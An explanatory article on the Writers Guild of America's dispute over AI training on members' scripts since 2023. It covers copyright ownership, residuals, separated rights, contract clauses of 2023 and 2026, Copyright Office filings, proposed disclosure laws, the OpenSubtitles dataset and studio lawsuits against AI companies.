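# The Writers Guild of America on AI training data and copyright since 2023

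## Why writers have a stake in copyrights they do not own

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) is a pair of labour unions, the Writers Guild of America West (WGAW) and the Writers Guild of America East (WGAE), that represent American film and television writers. Since 2023 the guild has campaigned against companies that train AI models on its members' scripts without consent. It calls this theft and argues that the copying falls outside fair use, the US rule that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Its position is unusual because the studios own most of the copyrights in those scripts.

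The two unions are separate organisations, but they bargain together. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates for the studios and streaming services. The unions' collective contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), sets minimum pay and other terms for writers at every company that signs it. The 2023 contract text in the Los Angeles Times' *What’s really inside the Hollywood writers’ deal?* (2023) lists ABC, CBS and NBCUniversal as parties alongside the AMPTP, and a long exhibit lists production companies including 20th Century Studios, Columbia Pictures, HBO Films and Amazon Studios. That contract followed a 148-day strike, and its successor took effect in May 2026.

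### What the studio owns and what the writer keeps

When a studio hires someone to write a script, US copyright law treats the script as a work made for hire. The studio is then its legal author as well as its owner, and decides whether to film it, license it or sue someone who copies it. A writer who sells a finished script, instead of writing one on assignment, owns the copyright at first but normally transfers it in the sale.

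The guild has used the MBA to win back part of what ownership would have given its members. Residuals, the most familiar part, are payments writers receive when a company reuses their work, for instance by repeating an episode or licensing a film to a streaming service. Only writers with a final screen credit receive them. Even a writer who contributed heavily to the shooting script gets none without one, according to the WGA's *Residuals Survival Guide* (2025).

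Credit is therefore worth money, and the guild makes the final decision on who receives it. If writers disagree about who deserves a credit, three independent arbiters read the drafts and decide. For films, the contract requires the studio to accept their decision.

Separated rights come closer to ownership. Copyright includes distinct rights, such as the rights to publish, stage and adapt a work, and the MBA transfers some of them from the studio to writers of original material. WGA East's guide *Separated Rights* explains how the terms differ between film and television. A film writer with a story credit on an original script gets the right to publish the script and, after a waiting period, may be able to put on a stage version. The writer with the "Created by" credit on an original television series keeps broader rights, which the contract calls reserved rights. These cover almost everything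 outside television, including stage, film, book, merchandising, radio and interactive versions, and any other right "now known or known in the future".

A studio can buy these reserved rights, but only through a separate negotiation, document and payment. If it then leaves them unused for several years, they generally go back to the writer, unless the studio paid well above the minimum at the start and bought them outright. A series based on a novel or play usually carries no separated rights, and a writer does not acquire them by writing an episode of a series someone else created.

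### One episode, from script to reuse

For example, a studio might make a half-hour comedy for a broadcast network's prime-time schedule. One writer creates the series, and another takes an assignment to write a third-season episode.

The studio pays the episode's writer at least $32,270 for the story and script, the minimum until May 2027 under the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026). It pays in instalments as drafts arrive, whether or not it approves of them. In return, it owns the script and will own the finished episode. Suppose the writer then gets sole "Written by" credit.

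The script fee covers the network's first broadcast of the episode, so the writer gets nothing more for it. The MBA does require a payment to the series creator, because it treats each new episode as a kind of sequel to the creator's original material.

Some months later the network repeats the episode in prime time. The WGA guide works through a case of this sort, a repeat of *St. Denis Medical* on NBC in August 2025, for which the credited writer was due $13,781 and the creator $2,572. (Those amounts come from the 2023 contract, so they are a little out of step with the script fee above.)

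Next the studio licenses the episode to a streaming service. The writer's payment now depends on revenue, at 1.2% of what the studio takes in. If the licence is worth $1 million over five years and the studio receives $50,000 of it in one quarter, the writer gets $600 for that quarter, and $12,000 in total once the studio has received the full sum. If one person had earned the "Story by" credit and another the "Teleplay by" credit, the first would have received 25% of this money and the second 75%.

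Finally, if an AI developer finds the script or the episode's subtitles online and trains a model on them without a licence, the studio receives nothing, so the writer's 1.2% also comes to nothing. Even with a licence, it is unclear whether the writer would be paid, because the guide defines ten markets for a film or programme, from cinemas to free streaming with advertisements, and AI training is not one of them. Under the 2026 contract, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, a studio that licenses scripts for commercial AI training must notify the guild, which can then ask to discuss payment.

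So the episode's writer has a financial interest in the copyright but depends on the studio to act on it. The writer cannot license the script to an AI developer and generally cannot sue one for copying it. The creator's position may be stronger if the reserved rights turn out to include a right over AI training. That possibility explains much of the wording the guild obtained in 2023.

### How training copies a text

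A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces a probability for each word that might come next. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine those probabilities.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a study of whether developers need permission for their training material, describes how developers train a language model. The model's weights begin as random numbers, so its output is meaningless at first. Software breaks each training text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. The software compares the prediction with the actual token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely.

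One of the Office's examples is a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it adjusts the model's weights so that "people" becomes slightly more probable after "There are few". A sentence in another book in the collection begins "There are few sights" and shifts the weights in a different direction. Over a great many examples, the weights come to reflect general patterns of language. Developers want this general ability rather than memorised text, although models can also memorise passages. Models train on screen dialogue in the same way.

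All of this requires copying, because a developer has to acquire the works, store them, clean them and sort them into a dataset. The Copyright Office found that this stage clearly involves the copyright owner's exclusive right to reproduce a work, according to *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025), an account of the study by the intellectual-property news site IPWatchdog. Training itself may also infringe if it leaves the model with weights that can generate verbatim copies. Further copying can happen after training, when a system looks up documents to answer a user's request or when its output reproduces a protected work. Deleting the dataset afterwards makes no difference to the infringement analysis, according to the law firm Cline Williams' summary, *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

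Copying without permission infringes copyright unless some exception covers it, and developers rely on fair use. US courts decide fair use case by case, weighing four factors:

- The purpose and character of the use, which includes whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.
- The nature of the copied work, where creative writing such as a script generally gets stronger protection than a factual text.
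- The amount of the work that the user copied, judged against what the purpose reasonably required.
- The effect on the market for the work, under which the Office considers lost sales, lost licensing income and market dilution, the harm that a flood of competing AI output might do even if it copies no single work.

The fourth fair use factor is not well suited to screenwriters' claims. It concerns harm to the market for a copyrighted work, and here a studio owns the copyright. A writer who loses a job to a cheaper machine has suffered a different kind of harm, which market dilution comes closest to describing.

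### What the guild asked for in 2023, and what it got

The guild set out its initial position before its contract covered AI. On 17 May 2023, two weeks into the strike, the Copyright Office held a listening session on AI and audiovisual works. The screenwriter John August spoke for WGAW. Representatives of the Directors Guild of America and the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios on law and policy, also spoke.

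In his opening remarks, published as *AI and Copyright* (2023), August conceded that writers who work under the MBA do not own the copyright in what they write. They instead have contractual rights, including residuals. But he said that copyright was created to protect authors from appropriation and theft, and that a discussion of AI should "remember the human authors and not just the corporations who employ them".

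This argument has an obvious difficulty as a reading of existing law, which treats the corporation as the author of a work made for hire. It makes better sense as a plea about policy, because the Copyright Office advises Congress, which can write rules that benefit people other than copyright owners. The guild followed August's remarks with a formal comment to the Office that October.

In May 2023, the guild's immediate dispute over training was with the studios. August told the session that the guild had proposed to bar them from using scripts written under the MBA to train AI programs that would create derivative works. The companies rejected the proposal. August said they would not discuss it, except to say that the technology was new and that they did not want to limit their future use of it.

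The contract that ended the strike contains no such ban. What it has is a reservation of rights, in paragraph F of a new Article 72 on generative AI. Both sides acknowledge there that the law is uncertain and changing fast, and each reserves all its rights except where the article expressly deals with them. An example follows. It provides that the article does not stop a writer who still holds reserved rights under Article 16.B, or the guild acting for that writer, from making a particular claim. The claim is that using the writer's material "to train, inform, or in any other way develop GAI software or systems" falls within those reserved rights and is "not otherwise permitted under applicable law". (GAI is the contract's abbreviation for generative AI.)

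Article 16.B is the television part of the MBA, so the example covers only television writers who still hold reserved rights, typically the creators of original series. It does not mention film writers, whose separated rights come from Article 16.A, and it would not cover the writer of the comedy episode above. Those writers have to rely on the general sentence, which reserves "all rights" for each party and so protects the studios' position as much as theirs.

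The guild has described the clause more broadly. In its summary for members, the WGA (2023) said it reserved the right to assert that using writers' material to train AI is "prohibited by MBA or other law". *Artificial Intelligence*, the WGA's page on members' rights, still had the same wording in November 2026. The Authors Guild, an American association of authors, likewise took the reservation to cover any writer. On either reading, the WGA kept the right to make the argument but did not win a ruling on it. To succeed with the claim in the example, it would have to show that training is among the rights the writer retained and that no other law, including fair use, permits it anyway.

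The rest of Article 72 covers AI in the writing process. AI output cannot count as literary material or reduce a writer's pay or credit. A company must disclose any AI-generated text it gives a writer, and it cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write. It must also meet with the guild twice a year, on request, to discuss its use of AI.

Writers do not hold the copyright in most of their scripts, but they earn income when those scripts are reused, and they worry that models trained on the scripts will take their work. The studios hold the copyright, so they can sue AI developers, license scripts to them, or do neither. The developers say they need no permission from either group because training is fair use. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, people on their side of the debate also argue that nobody could practically obtain licences for the volume and variety of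 material that leading models need. If the developers are wrong about fair use, they need the studio's permission in most cases, and the writers would still have to negotiate with the studios for a share of any payment.

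## What the guild asks of the Copyright Office and lawmakers

On 30 October 2023, a month after the strike ended, WGA West and WGA East filed a joint comment with the US Copyright Office. The Office had opened an inquiry into copyright and AI that August, and in its Federal Register notice (2023) it cited the writers' strike as one of the disputes over the technology. The guild also gave its members a form for sending their own comments. WGA West put the number who did so at more than 400, and WGA East put it at more than 500. The Office received more than 10,000 comments in total.

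In *Speaking to the FTC about generative AI*, John August (2023) had explained earlier that month why the guild was turning to government. He told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency responsible for consumer protection and fair competition, that the guild's new contract covered the film and television studios, but that it had no contract with companies like Google, Facebook and OpenAI, which were doing most of the real work in AI. A writers' strike also gives the guild little leverage over a company that employs no screenwriters.

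August called training on members' work "theft, not fair use". He also offered the FTC an argument that does not depend on who owns a script. He said writers are in effect tiny businesses, each selling a distinctive style and voice. He argued that a developer that takes their work and sells cheap imitations is using stolen goods to undercut them, which might be an unfair method of competition, as an FTC commissioner had recently suggested. His example was that anyone could ask ChatGPT to write "in the style of" a particular writer. This complaint fits competition law better than copyright law, which protects what a writer has written but not the writer's style.

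### Fair use, consent and payment

The Hollywood Reporter reported in November 2023 that the Hollywood unions had argued in comments to the Copyright Office that fair use does not cover copying works into AI systems. They relied on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a decision from earlier that year in which the Supreme Court said judges must weigh how far a use transforms the original against how commercial it is. On that reasoning, a company has a weaker claim to fair use if it scrapes scripts from the internet to build a paid product when it could have sought a licence.

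The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, argued that the analysis should include its members' losses even though they don't hold the copyrights. Its contracts require negotiation, consent and payment when a company reuses a work in another market, and the union said this is part of the work's value. For writers, the argument adds less than it seems to when the residual is a percentage of the studio's licensing income, as it is when a studio licenses a broadcast episode to a streaming service. In those cases, a court that counts the studio's lost licence fee has already counted the writer's share.

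The Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO, a coalition of 24 unions that includes WGAE, said in *DPE's Response to the U.S. Copyright Office AI Study's Request for Information* (2023) that developers should get permission before training on a work. It rejected an opt-out system, under which developers could train unless the owner objected, because the burden would fall on the owner. It also opposed a compulsory licence, which would let developers use works without the owner's agreement in return for payment. It said unions were the best bodies to run any collective licensing for their members because they already negotiate residuals, which came to over $2.8 billion in 2021 for members of five entertainment unions, including WGAE. It also said developers should have to keep and disclose training records, and courts should award damages if someone could show that a developer had used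 a work without recording it.

Most of these terms would first protect the copyright owner, which for a screenplay is normally the studio. The guild is trying to address that problem with its proposal on moral rights.

### Moral rights

Moral rights belong to the author of a work even after its copyright is sold. The two main ones are attribution, which lets authors claim credit for their work and refuse it for work that is not theirs, and integrity, which lets them object to alterations. The Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty, requires member countries to protect both.

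In its filing to the Copyright Office, the Directors Guild of America (DGA), joined by the WGA, asked for moral rights. According to The Hollywood Reporter, the guilds wanted them in case the courts proved unable to deal with AI training. With these rights, the law would recognise writers and directors as the original authors of their work, giving them more financial and creative control over it even when a studio owns the copyright. The DGA complained in the filing that the rule on works made for hire gives producers "a significant power that is taken away from American audiovisual creators". The guilds' contracts make up for some of this but, as the DGA pointed out, do not bind AI companies, whereas a statutory right would.

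It is less clear that the usual moral rights would cover training. A developer that copies a script into a dataset does not take a name off the credits or release an altered film. The right of integrity might apply to a model's output, such as a film turned into a virtual-reality experience with AI, which the union coalition gave as an example of mutilation. But a right to refuse training or charge for it goes beyond attribution and integrity, and Congress would have to add it specifically.

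Congress has long been reluctant to grant even ordinary moral rights, as *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights* (Bambauer and Woods, 2024) recounts. The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989 without adding moral rights to its law, and the moral rights it later added covered only fine art. Screenwriters briefly benefited from a 1988 law on film preservation. Anyone who distributed a materially altered version, such as a colourised one, of a film on a national registry had to label it and state that the original director and screenwriter had taken no part in the changes. Congress repealed the rule four years later, although the Register of Copyrights, the head of the Copyright Office, had recommended expanding moral rights for films.

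Bambauer and Woods expect new proposals to fail as well, and advise reformers to make economic arguments instead of ones based on the author's personality. Much of the guild's case is already economic, but moral rights would put the studios at a disadvantage. If writers and directors kept these rights, each of them might be able to object when a studio altered or licensed a film, or ask for payment to not object.

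### The studios' answer

The studios wanted the law left as it was. The Motion Picture Association said in its *MPA Comments to the U.S. Copyright Office* (2023), filed on the same day as the guild's comment, that it had no reason to think existing copyright doctrines would be inadequate. It saw "no need for legislation or special rules" at that time.

Like the studios and unlike the unions, Meta and OpenAI told the Office that existing law was enough, but the studios and developers agreed on little else. In its reply comments that December, the Motion Picture Association argued at length against the developers' reading of the law. It said that training involves copying, whatever euphemisms developers use for it. Some developers and law professors had argued for a doctrine of "non-expressive use", under which copying would be fair if it only served to extract patterns from a work. The association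 said no court had endorsed such a doctrine. It also opposed a blanket exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, arguing that developers who wanted certainty could buy licences.

The association was just as opposed to a blanket rule against training. Fair use depends on the facts, so in its view nobody could say in advance that training on copyrighted works is always, or never, infringement. It said, for example, that fine-tuning a model on the James Bond films to make a competing film for the same audience would probably count against the developer.

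Its other objections concerned issues that matter to the guild. It argued that copyright in style would expose creators to lawsuits over something too vague to define, and that requiring studios to label AI-generated material in fictional entertainment would probably violate the First Amendment. The guild has supported labelling. WGAE endorsed a Senate bill on it in 2023, and WGAW endorsed a House bill on technical standards for it in April 2026.

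The MPA's members own films that AI developers copy, but they also use AI tools and want to develop more. If courts decide fair use case by case, the members can sue over the copying without committing to rules that might later restrict their own use of AI.

### Making developers disclose what they copied

Copyright owners can hardly sue over training, or charge for it, if they don't know about it, and developers have mostly kept their datasets secret. The guild's unions have backed three bills that would change this.

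Both unions endorsed the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Representative Adam Schiff introduced in April 2024. It would require developers to disclose all copyrighted works they used to build or alter a training dataset. A writer could then search a public list for a script, even if the studio had no interest in doing so.

WGAE also endorsed Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act, which is not among the measures on WGAW's list of its policy work. Under this bill, rightsholders who believed in good faith that a developer had copied their work into a model could subpoena the training records. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. (Record companies had put a similar subpoena scheme to the Copyright Office in 2023.)

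According to WGA East, the rightsholders would include people with separated rights. So the creator of an original television series might be able to demand the records without the studio's help, while the writer of a later episode could not. The presumption would cover only the copying, so a developer could still argue fair use.

In California, WGAW supported Assembly Bill 412, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025. The union sent its letter of support on 11 March, according to its *Public Policy Documents*, and in December it gave a statement to two legislative committees at their joint hearing on AI and copyright. The bill would require developers to tell copyright owners how they had used the owners' material to train generative AI. Studios own the copyright in most scripts, so developers would usually have to tell the studio.

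Schiff's bill lapsed without passing when that Congress ended in January 2025. Neither union lists any of the three as having become law. WGA West last updated its list on 13 November 2026.

The guild and the studios are closest to agreement on the guild's request for disclosure. The Motion Picture Association said in 2023 that it did not oppose disclosure rules, provided they applied only to companies that offer AI to the public and train it on unlicensed material. Under such rules, a studio that trained a tool on its own films would have nothing to report. Writers might well want to know about that training too, and the union coalition had asked for searchable records that unions could consult.

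### Registration and the 116 episodes

In May 2025 WGAW took a narrower set of requests to the Copyright Office. They concerned registration, the process by which owners record their copyrights with the Office. Its guidance since March 2023 has been that only humans can be authors, so applicants are supposed to disclaim material that AI generated, which means identifying it and giving up any claim to it. Film and television writers seldom register anything themselves, but their contractual rights give them a direct stake in the process, the union argued in the Writers Guild of America West's *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting on May 14, 2025* (2025). It asked the Office to:

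- make clear that AI material from a prompt "in the style of" a particular artist gets no copyright, even if a human edits it;
- give examples of AI use too minor to matter, particularly in screenwriting, where a writer might use AI-generated search results without having asked for them;
- set out who is responsible for disclaiming AI-generated parts of a work made for hire;
- let the people who create such works report confidentially that their employer failed to disclaim AI material;
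- publish fuller disclaimers in its online catalogue and make them easy to search.

These measures would help writers check on their employers. A studio might be tempted to register a partly AI-generated script as wholly human work, and the writer who revised it would be well placed to know the claim was false. The MPA, by contrast, criticized the Office's human-authorship requirement in 2023 as "too rigid," saying it overlooked the creativity of people who use AI as a tool.

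WGAW also complained about training at the same meeting. One of its two representatives was John Rogers, a board member who co-created *Leverage* and *Leverage: Redemption*, which together have 116 episodes. The union told the Office that OpenAI and other developers had stolen all 116 episodes, along with more of his work, to train their models. Rogers had learned this from The Atlantic's searchable database of the OpenSubtitles dataset, a collection of film and television subtitles.

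A database of this kind can show that an episode's subtitles are in the dataset, but not which companies trained on them. The guild needed The Atlantic's reporting to identify the companies. When it cited this reporting to the studios in December 2024, the companies included Apple, Meta, Anthropic, Salesforce and Nvidia, according to Advanced Television's *WGA tells studios to sue AI trainers* (2024). The guild's letter to the Copyright Office offers no further evidence about OpenAI, so its claim about the episodes is better supported than its claim about OpenAI.

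### The training report and the Register's dismissal

The Copyright Office had released a pre-publication version of its report on AI training on 9 May 2025, five days before the meeting. Within days of the release, the Trump administration dismissed the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter.

The Writers Guild of America West told the Copyright Office that it was concerned about Shira Perlmutter's dismissal and pleased with the Office's report, which had acknowledged that developers train without authorisation on copyrighted works to produce competing content. The Writers Guild of America East's more combative *Statement on the Firing of Shira Perlmutter* (2025) demanded her immediate reinstatement and called the dismissal unlawful, arguing that she worked for the legislative branch and the executive had no authority to fire her. It also said her findings ran against the financial interests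 of Trump allies who own AI companies, naming Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

WGAE said it agreed with the Office that training through unauthorised access to copyrighted material "goes beyond established fair use boundaries". The Office's conclusion was more qualified. According to *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, some training will be fair use and some will not. Noncommercial research is more likely to be fair use if it does not allow anyone to reproduce the works. Commercial uses that generate competing expressive content are unlikely to be, especially if the developer got the works illegally, such as from a pirate site.

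So the Office does not treat a lack of permission as decisive, although WGAE's statement implied that it was. The report still gives screenwriters some support, because a commercial model that writes scripts after training on other people's scripts looks much like the case the Office viewed least favourably. The Office did not directly decide whether scraping publicly available material counts against a developer, though it noted that "publicly available" does not mean "authorized".

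The Office's position on legislation was closer to the MPA's. It saw no need to change copyright law and thought government intervention was premature while voluntary licensing was growing, according to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Issues Pre-Publication Version of Report Regarding Generative AI Training*. It also thought various kinds of training were likely to be transformative, which helps developers on the first fair use factor. But it shared the union coalition's doubts about compulsory licensing. No chapter of the report is about moral rights.

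The Authors Guild, which was suing OpenAI at the time, welcomed much of the Copyright Office's report but acknowledged in *US Copyright Office AI Report Part 3* that the report "does not choose sides" between AI companies and rightsholders. The Office had promised a final version soon, with no substantive changes expected. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025) reported that the Office had still not issued one that July and that it was uncertain how far the report would become Office policy.

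### The European filings

WGAW has also lobbied the European Union, where copyright law contains exceptions for text and data mining. In 2023 the union coalition criticised these exceptions for letting technology companies copy works without consent or payment. European rules matter to American writers because many of the same models are sold in Europe, and any disclosure rule could reveal what they were trained on.

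The union made its first submission on 17 September 2024, a day before the deadline, in a consultation on general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The European AI Office had invited responses from developers, rightsholders, academics and public authorities. In its *EWC Contribution to the AI Office Consultation*, the European Writers' Council called on the office to clarify the scope of the mining exceptions before drafting a code of practice. In November 2026 WGAW responded to another EU consultation, this one on copyright and generative AI.

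## The dispute with the studios over lawsuits and licences

On 18 November 2024 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that AI companies had trained models on dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. He had seen the dataset cited in papers about language models and downloaded it, according to a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *There’s No Longer Any Doubt That Hollywood Writing Is Powering AI*. Writers had already suspected something like this, and they could now look up their own episodes. Within a month the guild was demanding that the studios sue.

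### Where the subtitles came from

The dialogue came from OpenSubtitles.org, a website launched in 2005 that offers free subtitles. Its users typically extract them from DVDs, Blu-ray discs and internet streams with optical character recognition, which turns images of words into text, and upload them to the site. The site had more than 9 million files in over 100 languages and dialects, according to Reisner's report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Popular A.I. Training Set Includes Data from OpenSubtitles*.

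AI developers scraped these files. In 2020, some of the files went into The Pile, a widely used training collection that also includes Wikipedia articles, patent filings and a set of pirated ebooks, according to Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025). The films and shows covered include every Best Picture nominee from 1950 to 2016, at least 616 episodes of *The Simpsons* and all of *The Wire*, according to The A.V. Club's *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts*.

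A subtitle file contains the spoken lines of a script but not the scene descriptions, stage directions or anything cut before release. These omissions probably make little difference to copyright. Nieman Lab reported that the Copyright Office and the courts have regularly treated subtitles as derivative works, so a studio's existing registration of a film would likely cover them.

The Atlantic named Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Bloomberg among the companies that had used the subtitle dataset. Nieman Lab added EleutherAI, Cerebras and "dozens of other AI companies". Bloomberg had documented its use in a 2023 paper on its model BloombergGPT, but declined to comment to Nieman Lab. Anthropic and Meta did not immediately respond to the Los Angeles Times for its article *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI*. There is good evidence that these companies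 trained some models on the subtitles, but it doesn't show that all their products depend on them.

### The guild's letter and Article 50

On 11 December 2024 the leaders of both unions wrote to the chief executives of Warner Bros. Discovery, Disney, Paramount Global, NBCUniversal, Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM Studios. They said the studios had "done nothing to stop this theft" and that this inaction had harmed WGA members. They added that the technology companies were now trying to sell the studios expensive services built on the stolen work. They said the studios should take "immediate legal action" against any company that had trained AI on members' writing.

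Apple was not among the recipients, although it makes both television and AI models, and one of its companies is on the list of employers covered by the 2026 contract.

In a letter printed in full in TheWrap's *WGA Calls on Studios to Take ‘Immediate Legal Action’ on AI Companies*, the guild argued that the studios already had a duty to act because the MBA "expressly requires the studios to defend their copyrights on behalf of writers". It cited Article 50, under which studios hold certain rights reserved to writers "in trust". The guild reasoned that these include the right to use the work for AI training, so the studios have a fiduciary duty (a duty to act in the writers' interest) to protect it.

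The contract firmly supports some of this. WGA's *Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2020) provides that the copyright owner holds the writer's reserved rights in trust. Its list of those rights does not mention AI training, but the list is expressly incomplete, and training isn't obviously one of the television rights that go to the studio.

However, the trust covers far less than the studios' libraries. Article 50, headed "Copyright (Television)", places in trust only the rights reserved under Article 16.B, so it doesn't help the writers of the 53,000 films. The trust also excludes most television episodes, because someone who writes for an established series, like the writer of the third-season comedy episode, has no reserved rights for the studio to hold.

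Even a creator's claim may be narrow. Of the 116 *Leverage* episodes that John Rogers raised with the Copyright Office, the trust would most clearly cover the script that launched the original series, assuming its writers kept their reserved rights. A creator could argue that later episodes also contain the original characters and format, but that argument is harder to make than a claim to every line of dialogue.

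Article 50 also covers lawsuits that a writer brings over a reserved right. It does not require the studio to start a suit, but the studio must join the writer's suit if the writer's lawyer advises that the studio is a proper or necessary party and the writer agrees to cover the studio's losses. A studio that refuses is in breach only if its refusal deprives the writer of the chance to sue.

The guild could reply that a trustee normally has to take reasonable steps to protect what it holds, whatever else the contract provides. A studio would answer that the parties had already agreed what should happen when someone infringes a reserved right, and that the writer was to act first. On the contract's wording alone, the studio's argument seems stronger. The 2023 contract also left open whether training is a reserved right at all, though the letter treats this as settled.

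Article 50 may be more useful to creators who want to sue for themselves. It requires the studio to sign over any interest it has in the reserved rights through a quitclaim, a transfer that makes no promise about what the interest includes. A creator could try to use the quitclaim to bring a case against an AI developer, but would still have to pay for the case and defeat a fair use defence.

### Why the studios hesitated

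The Los Angeles Times reported that the seven studios either declined to comment or did not respond. According to the newspaper, most major studios had not announced deals with AI companies because the law was unsettled, nobody was sure how to value a studio's library for AI purposes, and studios worried about protecting their intellectual property.

The same uncertainty is a reason not to sue. A studio that sued and lost on fair use would help establish that developers can train on its library without paying, which would destroy much of the library's licensing value. Some studios were also talking to technology companies about AI tools. Lionsgate, which did not receive the guild's letter, announced in September 2024 that the AI company Runway would build it a custom model for work such as storyboarding. This fits the Motion Picture Association's preference for having courts decide fair use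 case by case.

Smaller copyright owners had more freedom to decide whether to sue, but less money to do it. The documentary director Alex Gibney, who has over a dozen films in the dataset, told Nieman Lab that his own companies or other backers owned the copyrights, and that he had notified his lawyers. Nancy Kates, who directed *Regarding Susan Sontag*, said she would consider joining a class action but would not sue on her own. A screenwriter working for a studio usually cannot do either.

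Writers were also debating how much of this they could change. In *They Ate Our Scripts*, an episode of their screenwriting podcast, August and Mazin (2024) discussed writers' anger at the news and its legal and ethical implications. They offered strategies for "picking the right hills to die on", and the episode's links included the Serenity Prayer, which asks for the wisdom to tell what can be changed from what cannot. A demand that the studios sue was hard to win because the guild had no clear contractual way to force them.

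### The studios sue over characters

Some of the studios began suing AI companies six months after the letter, though over a different kind of copying. On 11 June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, whose software generates pictures from written prompts. Warner Bros. Discovery sued Midjourney that September, and in the same month the three studios jointly sued MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the video generator Hailuo AI.

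These cases are mainly about characters. Disney and Universal's complaint reproduced Midjourney's pictures of characters such as Darth Vader, Shrek and the Minions, and Warner Bros. Discovery's did the same for Superman, Bugs Bunny and others. The studios also object to the copying involved in training, which Midjourney defends as fair use. But the models produce images and video, and The Atlantic had not named either company as a user of the subtitles.

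The studios probably began with characters because copying is easier to show. Anyone can compare a generated picture of Darth Vader with the original, whereas a language model can be trained on a thousand scripts without reproducing a recognisable line from any of them. A case about characters also lets the studios protect their most valuable property without committing themselves to the guild's view that all unlicensed training is theft.

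The suits could still help writers indirectly if a court ruled that training on films without permission is infringement. But they might not bring writers any money, because damages may not count as receipts on which a studio owes residuals.

### Disney's agreement with OpenAI

On 11 December 2025, exactly a year after the guild's letter, Disney announced an agreement with OpenAI. Disney would license more than 200 characters to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for three years so that users could make short videos with them. It would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

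The WGA told its members that the agreement appeared to sanction OpenAI's theft of their work. It said it would meet Disney to find out the terms, including how far users' videos would draw on members' writing. In the guild's view, OpenAI should have accounted for its past use of scripts before Disney agreed to the future use of its characters.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and Disney's licence and planned investment ended with it. By then the guild was negotiating its next contract, and it had seen that a studio could make a large AI deal without consulting the writers.

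### The 2026 clause

The contract talks took three weeks, and the guild also urgently needed money for its health fund, which had lost $122 million over 2023 and 2024, according to TheWrap's *WGA Reaches Tentative Deal With Studios and Streamers on 4-Year Contract*. The guild projected that the settlement would add at least $321 million to the fund. On AI training, the guild got a new paragraph in Article 72.

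The WGA (2026) memorandum of agreement, which has the binding text, requires a company to give the guild written notice of what it calls a "GAI License". A licence counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the company grants it to a "non-affiliated third party";
- it provides for compensation to the company;
- it covers the use of "literary material" written under the MBA;
- the purpose is to train a "public-facing commercially available" generative AI system to create new outputs.

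If the guild asks, the company must then meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", subject to confidentiality agreements.

The guild's summary of the contract says the clause covers licences for scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts", while the memorandum mentions only literary material. A studio that licensed finished episodes but not the scripts might argue that it had nothing to report. The guild could reasonably answer that the episodes contain the writer's dialogue, but its summary says the memorandum prevails if the two are inconsistent.

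The WGA page on members' AI rights is even less precise. It says companies must give the guild "written notice, including any remuneration for writers", which suggests that the notice must state what writers would be paid. The memorandum makes remuneration a subject for the meeting, and the words "if any" mean there may be none.

The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* concluded that licensing writers' work for AI would become "slightly more onerous". That seems fair. In 2023 the guild proposed barring studios from training AI on its members' scripts, and three years later it accepted a clause based on the assumption that studios may license them.

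That assumption could weaken the guild's argument about Article 50. If creators kept the right to use their work for AI training, a studio cannot license that right without them. A studio might now cite the 2026 clause as evidence that both sides understood the right to belong to the studio. The guild can point to the 2023 reservation of rights, which is still in the contract.

### Licensing 2,000 episodes

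Suppose a studio licenses the scripts of 2,000 half-hour comedy episodes to an unrelated AI developer for $40 million. The developer will use them to train a chatbot that it sells to the public. All the scripts were written under the MBA, including the third-season episode from the earlier example.

The studio has to notify the guild in writing, but the clause doesn't set a deadline or list what the notice must contain. Because it applies when a company "grants" a licence, the guild may hear about the deal only after the studio has signed it. The guild can ask for a meeting, but will probably have to agree to keep the terms confidential, which could stop it from telling the episode's writer what the studio was paid.

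At the meeting the guild might propose that writers get 1.2% of the licence fee, as they do when a studio licenses an episode to a streaming service. The fee works out at $20,000 an episode, so the credited writer would receive $240, and the writers of all 2,000 episodes would share $480,000. The guild could reasonably ask for much more, on the grounds that a streaming service doesn't use an episode to build a product that might replace the writer.

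The studio can refuse either figure. It has to meet and discuss the licence, but the clause sets no rate and doesn't send payment disputes to an arbitrator. The clause also doesn't let the guild or any writer veto the deal. The guild keeps its rights under federal labour law to seek information it needs to enforce the article, which might get it more detail than the notice provides. But the contract has a no-strike article and runs until May 2030, so the guild may have to wait until then to put serious pressure on the studios over a rate.

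Small changes to the deal would remove even the duty to notify. If the studio licensed the scripts to an AI company owned by its parent company, the licensee would be affiliated. If the developer built a private tool for the studio's staff, as Runway agreed to do for Lionsgate, the system would not be public-facing. A licence without compensation would also fall outside the clause, although the parties could disagree about whether free software or shares in the developer count.

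If the developer took the episodes' subtitles from the internet, there would be no licence to report, and the guild would again have to ask the studio to sue.

### Making scripts harder to copy

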